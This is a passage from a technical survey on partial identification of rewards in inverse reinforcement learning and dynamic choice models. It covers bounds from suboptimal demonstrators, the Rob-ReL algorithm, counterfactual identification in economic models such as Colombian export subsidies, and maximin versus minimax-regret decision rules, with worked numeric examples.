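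Larian and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 50 layouts, one of ordinary grids and one of grids containing lava. They held out ten layouts in each set and repeated the experiment ten times. For comparison, they also drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random. Policies trained on the chosen feedback had no regret on the held-out ordinary grids, whichever kind of feedback they used, and almost none on the held-out lava grids. Random feedback left noticeably more regret in both. Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback for the new method, requiring an average of 12 environments in the lava set, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

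The teacher who chooses the feedback in this method already knows the true reward function, which a researcher studying a real person would not. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen environments can be enough to convey a known reward, but not how to find those environments when the reward is unknown. The comparison also changed the choice of both environments and feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the environments.

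### An expert and some weaker demonstrators

A researcher who cannot change the environment may be able to observe more people in it. If everyone behaved optimally, the extra people would add little, but less skilled people try actions that an expert avoids. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team, which can observe its professionals, test drivers and young recruits. They assume the researcher knows an upper limit ξ on how much value each weaker demonstrator loses compared with the expert, from any starting state.

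If a weaker demonstrator takes actions that an expert avoids and still does fairly well, those actions cannot be much worse than the expert's. For example, if an expert takes the motorway and a driver who always takes the coast road loses at most 3, then the gap g(s, a) for the coast road is between 0 and 3.

In general, the value a demonstrator loses is the discounted sum of the gaps of the actions they take. If d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and p(a | s) is the demonstrator's policy, then

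Σ d(s) p(a | s) g(s, a) ≤ ξ,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. No gap is negative, so each one is at most ξ/(d(s)p(a | s)). When rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, a gap can otherwise be as large as 10. A demonstrator who always takes the action and loses at most 0.5 reduces this limit to 0.5. If they take it on one visit in ten, the limit may be as high as 5. A demonstrator who copies the expert adds nothing, and neither does one whose declared limit is 10 or more.

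The smaller set is never easier to estimate than the original. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating it can require many more observations when the weaker demonstrators choose actions at random, because the researcher must then estimate how often they take each action.

### Demonstrators with no expert among them

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an expert. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure d_k and a declared suboptimality level t_k, an upper limit on how far their expected return falls short of the best possible. The rewards consistent with this limit form a set, as in the earlier model of a person within t of the best, and Kim and colleagues intersect the sets for all demonstrators. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and they divide each occupancy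 measure by its total, so all returns are between 0 and 1.

A new demonstrator removes some rewards from the set exactly when

t_new < the largest shortfall of the new demonstrator under any reward still in the set.

This is hard to calculate, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let Z be the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. The set shrinks if t_new < α/Z, because it contains a reward that the new demonstrator then rules out. This reward is 1/Z for each pair already visited and 0 for the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under it, but the new demonstrator falls short by exactly α/Z. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of their time elsewhere, the condition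 holds if the declared level is below 0.002.

Kim and colleagues then measure the largest amount by which the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure d*, falls short of optimal under any of the remaining rewards. Both of their bounds assume that the declared levels do not exclude the rewards the researcher hopes to recover.

The first bound uses mixtures of demonstrators. A mixture with occupancy measure d has a shortfall of at most t, the average of its members' declared levels. Replacing the mixture with the optimal policy changes the return by at most the total difference between their frequencies, because no reward exceeds 1. The largest shortfall of the optimal policy is therefore at most

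Σ |d(s, a) − d*(s, a)| + t

for the best available mixture. If the frequencies differ by 0.05 in total and the average level is 0.02, the optimal policy falls short by at most 0.07 under every remaining reward. This is only useful if some mixture comes close to optimal behaviour.

The second bound allows every demonstrator to be poor, as long as they expose enough different mistakes. Write S(r, d) for the shortfall of behaviour d under reward r, and r·d for its return. Suppose a bad reward r makes the optimal policy fall short by more than δ. The researcher needs a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal and a demonstrator k such that

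(r − r′)·(d* − d_k) > 0 and t_k − δ ≤ S(r′, d_k) ≤ t_k.

In words, the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator must be larger under r than under r′, and the declared level must be nearly exact under r′. It follows that

S(r, d_k) = S(r, d*) + r·(d* − d_k) > δ + r′·(d* − d_k) = δ + S(r′, d_k) ≥ t_k.

The bad reward would make demonstrator k worse than declared, so the intersection excludes it. If the researcher can rule out every bad reward this way, the optimal policy's largest shortfall is at most δ.

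Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. They compared it with a maximum entropy method, which favours rewards that explain the observed frequencies. In one test, each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table gives the shortfall of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

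| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because none of its demonstrators was close to optimal. Most of them walked past any given portal, so a method that fits the frequency of behaviour would tend to assign little reward to using it. The figures are for the reward in each set that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy, not for the worst reward in the set. The simpler shrinkage condition cannot explain the gains either, because every demonstrator could start anywhere on the grid, which keeps α/Z below about 1/400, while the declared level was 0.1.

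In a second experiment, five simulated demonstrators answered arithmetic problems that required calls to software tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the other four. Kim and colleagues used an approximate version of their method to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, then checked how often it scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one. The rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. The experiment tested only the scoring, since it did not train a model to produce answers.

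No number of extra demonstrators in the same environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping leaves every shortfall unchanged. Extra demonstrators can put bounds on how bad the avoided actions are, but telling the two gym rewards apart still requires another environment, a different discount factor or another kind of data.

### Where the declared levels would come from

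The second bound needs accurate levels, because a level that is too low may exclude the true reward, and one that is too high may fail to exclude a bad one. But a demonstrator's shortfall depends on the reward function, which is what the researcher is trying to learn. Lap times would fully measure a racing driver's shortfall if only speed mattered, but then the team would already know the reward. If the team also cares about safety and wear on the car, lap times measure only part of the shortfall.

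Every demonstrator in the grid experiment had the same declared level of 0.1, whether they knew one portal or all twenty, so the experiment did not test whether accurate levels help. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with high values and gradually lowering them while monitoring performance on a validation task and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints.

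The researcher cannot tell from the constraints alone when to stop lowering the declared levels. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies the constraints even at a level of zero, and the set of rewards that satisfy them is never empty. Performance on a validation task could indicate that the levels are too low, but only if the researcher has another way to judge how well the machine is doing by the person's standards.

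## From a set of rewards to bounds on a quantity

The reward functions that satisfy all the constraints from the data can form a set with hundreds of dimensions, one for each reward that is still free to vary. A designer usually wants to know only one quantity, such as how much better one policy is than another by the person's standards. Each reward function in the set gives a value for that quantity, and the designer needs the range of these values.

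In the gym example, set the reward for staying out, o, to zero. The person's behaviour then implies

j = −1.9 − 0.9q and m = 0.1 + 0.1q,

where q can be anything, so a month of membership could be worth anything too. Suppose the researcher adds a mild assumption, that neither joining nor quitting is better than an ordinary month outside, so j ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0. Then q must be between −2.11 and 0, and m between −0.11 and 0.1. We still can't tell whether the gym does this person any good, but we do know that a month of membership makes little difference to them either way. The total nuisance of joining and then quitting is 2 under every reward function in the set, so the range of that quantity is a single point.

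### Two optimisations

Write h(r) for the quantity of interest under reward function r. The researcher finds the smallest value of h over the identified set, L, and the largest, U. If h is the difference in expected return between two policies with occupancy measures d₁ and d₂, it is linear in the reward:

h(r) = Σ [d₁(s, a) − d₂(s, a)] r(s, a).

Suppose one reward function in the set gives L and another gives U. If the set is convex, every weighted average of the two is also in it. With weight w on the second, the average gives (1 − w)L + wU, which takes every value from L to U as w goes from 0 to 1. The range is therefore an interval, and L and U are its sharp bounds. A set of two isolated reward functions would give two values with a gap between them. Most of the data we have considered produce convex sets, because error-free choices give linear inequalities on the reward, and exact choice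 frequencies under the Bradley–Terry or maximum causal entropy model give linear equations.

When the quantity is linear and there are finitely many linear constraints, each optimisation is a linear program, which standard software can solve even with many thousands of unknowns. If the set is bounded, the smallest and largest values occur at corners. In the four-outcome example, the person's two answers left the triangle y ≥ x ≥ 0.6, with corners at (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 1) and (1, 1). The advantage of C over B, y − x, is 0, 0.4 and 0 at these corners, so its bounds are 0 and 0.4.

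The difference needs to be bounded directly. Both x and y lie between 0.6 and 1, so subtracting one interval from the other would give −0.4 to 0.4, which wrongly allows B to be better than C. The separate intervals leave out the fact that y is at least x. Kitamura and Stoye make the same point about predicted demand, where joint bounds on two quantities can be considerably tighter than the separate bounds suggest.

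The unknowns can also be shares of a population. In the earlier example of drivers choosing among a coast road, a motorway and a hill road, they are the shares of drivers with each of the six possible rankings. The shares must add up to one and reproduce the two observed majorities of 70 per cent. Minimising and maximising the share who prefer the coast road to the hill road gives the earlier bounds of 40 and 100 per cent. Kitamura and Stoye mix populations, as we just mixed rewards, to prove that such bounds are sharp.

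### How Rob-ReL computes the interval

Lazzati and Metelli turn this idea into an algorithm called Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning), which estimates how much more one policy is worth than another to a particular person. Tasks have a fixed number of steps, H, with no discounting, and every reward is between 0 and 1.

Rob-ReL accepts three kinds of feedback, and each adds a constraint on the reward r. J(π; r) is the expected return of policy π, J*(r) is the best possible expected return, and G(ω; r) is the return of a single course of events ω.

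| Feedback | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A demonstrator follows policy π and falls short of the best by at most t | J(π; r) ≥ J*(r) − t |
| The person likes course ω₂ at least as much as ω₁ | G(ω₂; r) ≥ G(ω₁; r) |
| The person likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁ | J(π₂; r) ≥ J(π₁; r) |

The feedback can come from different environments, provided that they share the same states, actions and number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli introduce the third kind of feedback, policy comparisons. In their example, someone watches videos of two people driving and is asked who drives better. Policy comparisons help when chance affects what happens, because the judge compares averages over many courses of events, and rankings of single courses don't determine how those averages compare.

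Both kinds of comparison are linear in r. The demonstration constraint is harder, because it stands for one linear inequality for every policy that takes one fixed action in each state at each step. With 12 states, three actions and five steps, there are more than 10²⁸ of these policies. But J*(r) is the maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so the set is convex and a program can search it without listing the inequalities. (Another way is to treat the value of each state as an additional unknown, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program.)

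To find L, Rob-ReL starts from a reward of zero and gives each constraint a penalty weight. At each step, it adjusts the reward to lower h plus the weighted violations, and raises the weight of any constraint that the current reward violates. It checks the demonstration constraints by computing the best policy under the current reward. The average of the rewards from all the steps is an approximate solution, and a similar search that raises h instead gives U.

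The last step is to choose an estimate. If the researcher reports x, the truth could be as low as L or as high as U, so the largest possible error is

max(x − L, U − x).

Moving x towards either end of the interval reduces one of these terms and increases the other, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal. The best estimate is therefore the midpoint, (L + U)/2, and its error is at most half the width, (U − L)/2. Lazzati and Metelli call this half-width the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. The formula for the largest error works for any x, so a researcher can also use it to check an estimate from a different algorithm.

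Uninformativeness measures by degree what Skalse and colleagues treat as a yes-or-no question, whether every reward function in the set leads to the same answer. Suppose the set has two members, one making action a worth 1 and action b worth 0, and the other making a worth 0.99 and b worth 1. The best action differs between them, so the answer to the yes-or-no question is no, but choosing a loses at most 0.01 under either function.

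### What the guarantee covers

In practice, the researcher has to estimate the policies and transition probabilities from records. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data and computation, the error of the estimate is at most

(U − L)/2 + ε

with high probability, and that the half-width Rob-ReL reports is within ε of the true one. The number of recorded runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many. More runs do nothing to the first term, which comes from the failure of identification.

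The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint as a strict inequality. It therefore doesn't apply when the researcher declares the demonstrator exactly optimal, because nobody's return can exceed the best possible. It also doesn't apply when a person says that two courses of action are equally good.

The zero reward satisfies every constraint in the table, so the interval always includes zero. The researcher can therefore conclude at best that one policy is no worse than the other, however much feedback of this kind the person gives. To show that it is strictly better, the researcher needs something that fixes a scale, such as a statement that one course is better than another by at least 0.5. In the four-outcome example, setting A to 1 and D to 0 fixed the scale.

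### The road experiment

Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a simulated three-lane road, where each stretch of lane may contain a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. The driver can steer left, stay in the lane or steer right, and steering sometimes fails. A hypothetical person, Alice, values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1, a triangle at 0.2 and an empty stretch at zero. The task was to estimate how much better it is for Alice to steer right at all five steps than to steer left at all five. Under her true reward, the difference is 0.39.

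The algorithm received six pieces of feedback consistent with that reward: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of single courses. The demonstrator could fall short of the best by up to 1. Most of the comparisons used thresholds, such as 0.3 or 0.5, instead of simply requiring one side to be at least as good as the other.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference consistent with the feedback | −0.62 |
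| Largest difference consistent with the feedback | 1.02 |
| Estimate | 0.20 |
| True difference | 0.39 |
| Guaranteed error of the estimate | 0.82 |
| Largest possible error from an arbitrary consistent reward | 1.64 |

If an algorithm picked the reward function giving 1.02 and the truth was −0.62, it would be wrong by 1.64. Reporting the midpoint halves this worst-case error to 0.82, but doesn't necessarily reduce the actual error. Here the midpoint missed the truth by 0.19, and any reward function giving a difference between 0.20 and 0.58 would have come closer.

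The interval runs from −0.62 to 1.02, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which way Alice would rather the car steered. Sampling error can't explain this, because Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities. The optimisation doesn't seem to explain it either, since a separate check on a fine grid gave similar values. A method that returned a single reward would not have shown this uncertainty, and might have reported a difference of 1.02 without warning. The experiment has only three unknown rewards, so it shows how the method works but not how wide the intervals would be in a realistic task.

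Assuming that the demonstrator was exactly optimal might narrow the interval without any new data, but Lazzati and Metelli warn that the guaranteed error does not measure the added risk that the model is false. The 0.82 guarantee holds only if Alice's true reward is in the set.

Sometimes a researcher has to deliver a whole reward function because nobody yet knows what it will be used for. By the same reasoning, the best choice is then the reward function whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. If distance obeys the triangle inequality, this choice can at most halve the worst error, as in the road experiment. It may also lie outside the set. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three unknown rewards, in which the set consists of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all their weighted averages. If distance means the largest gap in any one reward, the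 best choice is (0, 0, 0), which is at most 1 away from every member. But the three rewards add up to at least 1 in every member of the set, so the data rule out (0, 0, 0).

### Which predictions behaviour settles

Rob-ReL compares two policies that are fixed in advance. Economists more often want to predict what people will do after a tax change or a road closure, when they choose a new policy that depends on their rewards. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when every reward function consistent with past behaviour gives the same prediction.

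Their condition follows from the formula π_a = M_a π_J + b_a, in which the payoffs of the reference action, π_J, are free. Suppose a policy change multiplies the payoffs of each action a by a known matrix H_a and adds a known amount g_a. Write M̃_a for the new version of M_a, in case the transition probabilities change too. The same formula must hold after the change, so the new behaviour depends on the payoffs only through

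H_a π_a + g_a − M̃_a(H_J π_J + g_J).

Substituting for π_a turns this into

(H_a M_a − M̃_a H_J) π_J + known terms.

The unknown π_J drops out exactly when H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J for every action a. The researcher can check this without knowing any payoffs, because M_a and M̃_a depend only on the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

Adding a known amount to any payoff always passes the test, since every H is then the identity matrix and M̃_a equals M_a. Removing an action also passes if the remaining actions keep the same transition probabilities. Changing a payoff by a percentage generally fails, because a percentage of an unknown number is also unknown. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change in payoffs pass whatever the transition probabilities are: adding known amounts, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and raising or lowering every payoff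 equally.

The two gym rewards illustrate the difference. Joining is worth −1.9 under the first and −0.1 under the second. Suppose the gym either gives new members a welcome gift worth 0.95 or simplifies its forms, which halves the negative reward for joining. Solving the model again for each case gives these monthly probabilities.

| | First reward: joins | First reward: quits | Second reward: joins | Second reward: quits |
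|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Gift worth 0.95 | 39% | 36% | 39% | 36% |
| Negative reward for joining halved | 39% | 36% | 27% | 27% |

The researcher can predict the effect of the gift without knowing which reward is right. Simpler forms could have the same effect as the gift or almost none.

Changes in the transition probabilities usually fail the test too, as when the gym began losing cancellation requests. With correct assumptions about the form of the payoffs, behaviour can still determine some of these predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show, for instance, that if a firm's profit depends in a known way on demand, its behaviour can determine how it would respond to more volatile demand, even though its entry and exit costs remain unknown.

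Predicting welfare requires more than predicting behaviour. If all payoffs double, the researcher can work out the new behaviour, but not how much better or worse off the person is. Payoffs that were all 5 higher would have produced the same past behaviour, but doubling them would raise welfare by an extra 5 each period. When the change adds known amounts to the payoffs, as the welcome gift does, past behaviour is enough to work out the change in welfare too.

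Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found the distinction in data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether landowners plant crops had set some of the unknown costs of switching land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices to estimate these costs and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. For an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, their predictions differed even in direction. Both versions fit the observed planting decisions, so checking the fit would not have revealed that only the first prediction was safe.

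### Bounding the other predictions

When the test fails, the matrix H_a M_a − M̃_a H_J shows how much the prediction can vary. In a later paper, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) prove that the possible new behaviours form a connected set whose dimension is the rank of this matrix, stacked over all actions. The rank counts the independent ways in which the unknown payoffs can affect the prediction. If it is zero, all possible values of those payoffs give the same prediction.

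For the simpler gym forms, M̃_a equals M_a, H_J is the identity, and H_a halves only the payoff for joining. The matrix is then

(H_a − I)M_a, with rows (−0.95, 0.45) and (0, 0).

Its rank is 1, so the possible predictions lie along a single curve even though the unknown payoffs o and q range over a plane. In general, a change that affects only a few payoffs leaves only a few dimensions of uncertainty about behaviour, however many states the model has.

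Extra assumptions can narrow the set of possible rewards. An equation, such as setting two payoffs equal, can lower the set's dimension. An inequality, such as requiring a cost to be positive, removes part of the set without changing its dimension.

For a single number, such as the average effect of a subsidy, the possible values again form an interval if the number varies continuously with the payoffs and the resulting behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the ends of this interval by minimising and maximising the number over the payoffs and the new behaviour together. The constraints on the payoffs are linear, but the equations linking the payoffs to the new behaviour are not, so this is no longer a linear or convex program. A solver can stop at a local optimum, which would make the reported interval too narrow. Kalouptsidi and colleagues start the search from several random points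 and report that standard software works well on large problems.

Their bounds assume that the distribution of the private shocks is known. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, relax that assumption with the same pair of optimisations, finding the smallest and largest predictions over all distributions within a chosen distance of the usual one. As that distance grows, the results approach the sharp bounds that hold without assuming a particular distribution.

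### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market where demand is either low or high. Operating earns the firm 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high, less a fixed cost of 0.5. Entering the market costs 5, and the firm recovers a scrap value of 4.5 when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.9. The researcher knows the firm's behaviour exactly and wants to predict the effect of a subsidy that pays 20 per cent of the entry cost.

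They add assumptions in three steps:

1. Staying out is worth zero, the earnings before costs are known, and neither the entry cost nor the fixed cost is negative.
2. The firm's profit is at least as high when demand is high. The entry cost is at least one period's profit, but no more than the average value of staying in the market forever.
3. The scrap value is the same whether demand is low or high.

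The table gives the long-run average effects of the subsidy.

| Effect of the subsidy | Truth | Step 1 | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in the market | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
| Value of the firm | 0.951 | 0 to 1.823 | 0.449 to 1.823 | 0.639 to 1.823 |

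The subsidy makes the firm spend less time in the market, because a firm that can re-enter cheaply is quicker to leave. Step 1 rules out an increase in time in the market, and step 2 shows that the effect is not zero. Neither step requires the researcher to know the entry cost.

The intervals are easier to understand if we work out what the firm's behaviour reveals about its costs. With the same scrap value whatever the demand, it implies

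entry cost − scrap value = 0.5,

scrap value + 10 × fixed cost = 9.5.

These leave one unknown. Together with the first two steps, they put the scrap value between about 2.8 and 9.5 and the entry cost between about 3.3 and 10. A subsidy of 20 per cent of the entry cost is therefore worth between about 0.67 and 2. The researcher could predict the effect of any known sum, so the only remaining uncertainty is the size of the subsidy. One end of each interval stays the same throughout because it corresponds to a firm with no fixed cost and an entry cost of 10, which all three steps allow.

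Step 3 lowers the dimension of the set of payoffs from two to one but hardly narrows the intervals, because some of the remaining payoffs are close to those that give the extreme predictions. The dimension of the set, like its area in the four-outcome example, can therefore be a poor guide to how much the researcher knows about a particular quantity.

The usual assumption that the scrap value is zero contradicts the first two steps. It would make the entry cost 0.5 and the fixed cost 0.95, so the firm would earn at least 1.05 after fixed costs in its first period, more than twice what it paid to enter. A researcher who finds that implausible has reason to reject the assumption, even though it gives a single answer.

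### Export subsidies in Colombia

In 2007, Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three ways of subsidising Colombian exporters. The government could add 2 per cent to export revenue, pay 28 per cent of the annual fixed cost of exporting, or pay 25 per cent of the cost of starting to export. They assumed that scrap values were zero and that entry and fixed costs did not vary with market conditions. Revenue subsidies raised exports the most per peso spent, followed by fixed-cost subsidies and then entry subsidies.

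Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the same three steps as for the simulated firm to 64 makers of knitted fabric, observed from 1981 to 1991. The table gives the estimated gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy.

| Subsidy | Step 1 | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.13 | 15.13 | 15.13 |
| Fixed cost | 11.63 to 17.12 | 11.73 to 13.34 | 11.92 to 12.61 |
| Entry cost | 6.06 to 13.19 | 7.86 to 12.87 | 8.88 to 9.36 |

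The revenue subsidy has a single value because it adds a known amount to a firm's payoff, while the other two pay a share of an unobserved cost. Step 1 alone puts the revenue subsidy ahead of the entry subsidy, and step 2 also puts it ahead of the fixed-cost subsidy. The intervals for the fixed-cost and entry subsidies separate only with step 3, which reproduces the full ranking. These are estimates from a small sample, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the three subsidies overlap even after step 3.

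Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that, under the first two steps, entry subsidies could be better than the others. The table doesn't quite establish this. The revenue subsidy does better than the entry subsidy throughout. The intervals for the fixed-cost and entry subsidies overlap, but the high values for one may come from different payoffs than the low values for the other. Bounding the difference between those two subsidies' ratios directly would resolve the second comparison, as it did for C and B.

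Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain why the scrap value matters so much. If firms recover more from leaving when export revenues are low, an entry subsidy encourages firms with low revenues to enter and leave while those with high revenues stay, so the average exporter sells more. Step 3 rules this pattern out by assuming that scrap values don't vary with market conditions. Shipping is one of the few industries with evidence on this, because ships have a demolition price, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that its scrap values vary greatly with market conditions.

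## Choosing by the worst case

Bounds can leave a decision open, as they did for the fixed-cost and entry subsidies in Colombia. An agent may have to act anyway. In the example with four outcomes, A is worth 1, D is worth 0, and the person's two answers put the value of C, y, between 0.6 and 1. Suppose the agent must deliver either C or a gamble that gives A with probability 0.75 and D otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.75 whatever y is, so C is better if y is above 0.75 and worse if below.

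### Two rules that disagree

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose lowest value over the identified set is highest. With J(π; r) for the expected return of policy π, as before, the agent solves

max over π of [ min over r of J(π; r) ],

where r ranges over the identified set. C could be worth as little as 0.6, and the gamble is worth 0.75, so the agent delivers the gamble.

Minimax regret starts from what a policy loses. The regret of π under r is J*(r) − J(π; r), its shortfall from the best possible return, and the agent solves

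min over π of [ max over r of (J*(r) − J(π; r)) ].

If y is 0.6, delivering C loses 0.15 compared with the gamble. If y is 1, delivering the gamble loses 0.25 compared with C. C has the smaller maximum regret, so the agent delivers C.

The rules disagree because maximin ignores how good C might be. Even if y were known to be between 0.74 and 1, a maximin agent would still choose the gamble, giving up a possible gain of 0.25 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

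The statistician Leonard Savage described minimax regret in 1954, without endorsing it. According to *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), it was applied to imprecisely known utilities only much later. Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with imprecisely known rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first appeared in 2009). They argue that a policy should count as bad under a reward function only if some other policy would do better under that same function. The rule also guarantees that if the chosen policy's largest regret is 0.15 and the true reward is in the set considered, no other policy could have been better by more than 0.15.

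### Mixing the options

The agent can reduce its largest regret further by choosing at random. If it delivers C with probability p, its regret is 0.15p when y is 0.6 and 0.25(1 − p) when y is 1. Raising p increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.625. The largest regret is then about 0.094.

| Choice | Value if y = 0.6 | Value if y = 1 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
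|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Gamble | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C with probability 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.906 | 0.656 | 0.094 |

This figure is an average before the random draw. After the draw, the person has either C or the gamble, and may have lost 0.15 or 0.25. If the same decision comes up many times, the agent can choose C five times in eight and keep the average loss below 0.1. For a decision made only once, the benefit is harder to explain to the person affected. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, raises this problem for medical treatment, where a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

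The best mixture is often far from even. In an earlier example with two possible reward functions, action a is worth 1 under the first and 0.99 under the second, while action b is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing a and b with equal probability, but that would lose 0.5 under the first function, whereas always choosing a loses at most 0.01 under either. The best mixture chooses a about 99 per cent of the time.

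Mixing doesn't help a maximin agent choose between C and the gamble, but it can help in other problems. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Always choosing the same action might give 0 every time, while tossing a coin each time gives 0.5 on average. An agent that could see its rewards would do better by trying one action and switching if it gave 0. However, if every weighted average of the two reward functions is also possible, both actions might give 0.5. In that case, observing rewards couldn't help the agent get more than 0.5, so the coin toss is still the best maximin policy.

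### Where the scale starts and how long it is

The convention of setting D to 0 and A to 1 can affect the agent's choices, although it doesn't affect the person's own.

| Convention | Lowest value of C | Lowest value of the gamble | Largest regret of C | Largest regret of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is 0 and A is 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C is 0 and A is 1 better than D | 0 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
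| D is 0 and C is 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Measuring from C instead of D subtracts y from every value. That means subtracting 0.6 under one reward function and 1 under another, which changes how values compare between reward functions, and a maximin agent now delivers C. Regret compares two values under the same reward function, so the subtracted amount cancels. (Subtracting the same constant under every reward function would change neither rule's choice.)

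Setting C to 1 divides every value by y, which stretches the scale more when y is low. The regret of C rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, and the two options tie under minimax regret. We cannot determine from the person's choices which scale is right. We would need to know whether the difference between A and D matters as much to a person with y = 0.6 as to one with y = 1.

Potential shaping acts like an added constant, because it shifts every policy's return from a given starting state equally. It therefore does not change regret, but it can make the worst-case return as low as we like. If a researcher knows exactly how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, the identified set still contains shaped reward functions under which every policy has an arbitrarily low return, so maximin cannot rank the policies. But each policy's regret in that environment is the same under every reward function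 in the set, so minimax regret selects the best policy.

Maximin can also fail on a bounded set of rewards. Rob-ReL's set always includes the zero reward and has no negative rewards, so every policy's lowest value is zero and maximin can't choose between policies. The zero reward doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

Worst-case regret can become unlimited when the machine faces a new decision. Suppose it can either make the gym-goer a member for life, without their having to join, or keep them out for life. If a month outside is worth 0, lifelong membership is worth 1 + q, where q is the reward for quitting. The person's behaviour is consistent with any q, so both options have unlimited regret. If the data came from error-free choices, even a small disagreement between the possible rewards would make regret unlimited, because the identified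 set is then a cone and the disagreement can be scaled up without limit. Lazzati and Metelli point out that worst-case methods therefore have to restrict the set to a bounded part, typically by requiring every reward to be between −1 and 1. They add that nobody knows what bias this introduces. We can work it out for the gym example.

| Limits on the rewards | Value of lifelong membership | Largest regret of membership | Largest regret of staying out |
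|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Joining and quitting are no better than a month outside | −1.11 to 1 | 1.11 | 1 |
| All between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All between −2 and 2 | −1 to 1.11 | 1 | 1.11 |

With limits of −1 and 1, exactly one reward function is consistent with the behaviour, and it makes the person indifferent to the gym. Doubling the limits makes membership the better choice under minimax regret, while the assumption about joining and quitting favours staying out. The behaviour is the same in every row, so a designer who chooses limits for convenience may be determining the decision without noticing.

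### Computing a maximin policy

Once the set is bounded, maximin is easy to compute if the set is a polytope, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities define it. Write those inequalities as Ar ≥ b. The expected return of a policy with occupancy measure d is d·r, so finding the policy's lowest value is a linear program in r. Suppose we can find a list of non-negative weights λ, one for each inequality, with Aᵀλ = d. Then every reward function in the set satisfies

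d·r = λ·(Ar) ≥ λ·b,

which proves that the policy is worth at least λ·b. The duality theorem of linear programming says that the best such weights give the lowest value exactly. The agent can therefore choose d and λ together to maximise λ·b, which is a single linear program. Grand-Clément notes that this works because the return is linear in the reward. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, and the corresponding problem with uncertain transitions is much harder.

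*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies maximin to demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with each weight between −1 and 1, and that each expert falls short of the best return by at most a declared amount. The experts may work in different environments if the features are the same.

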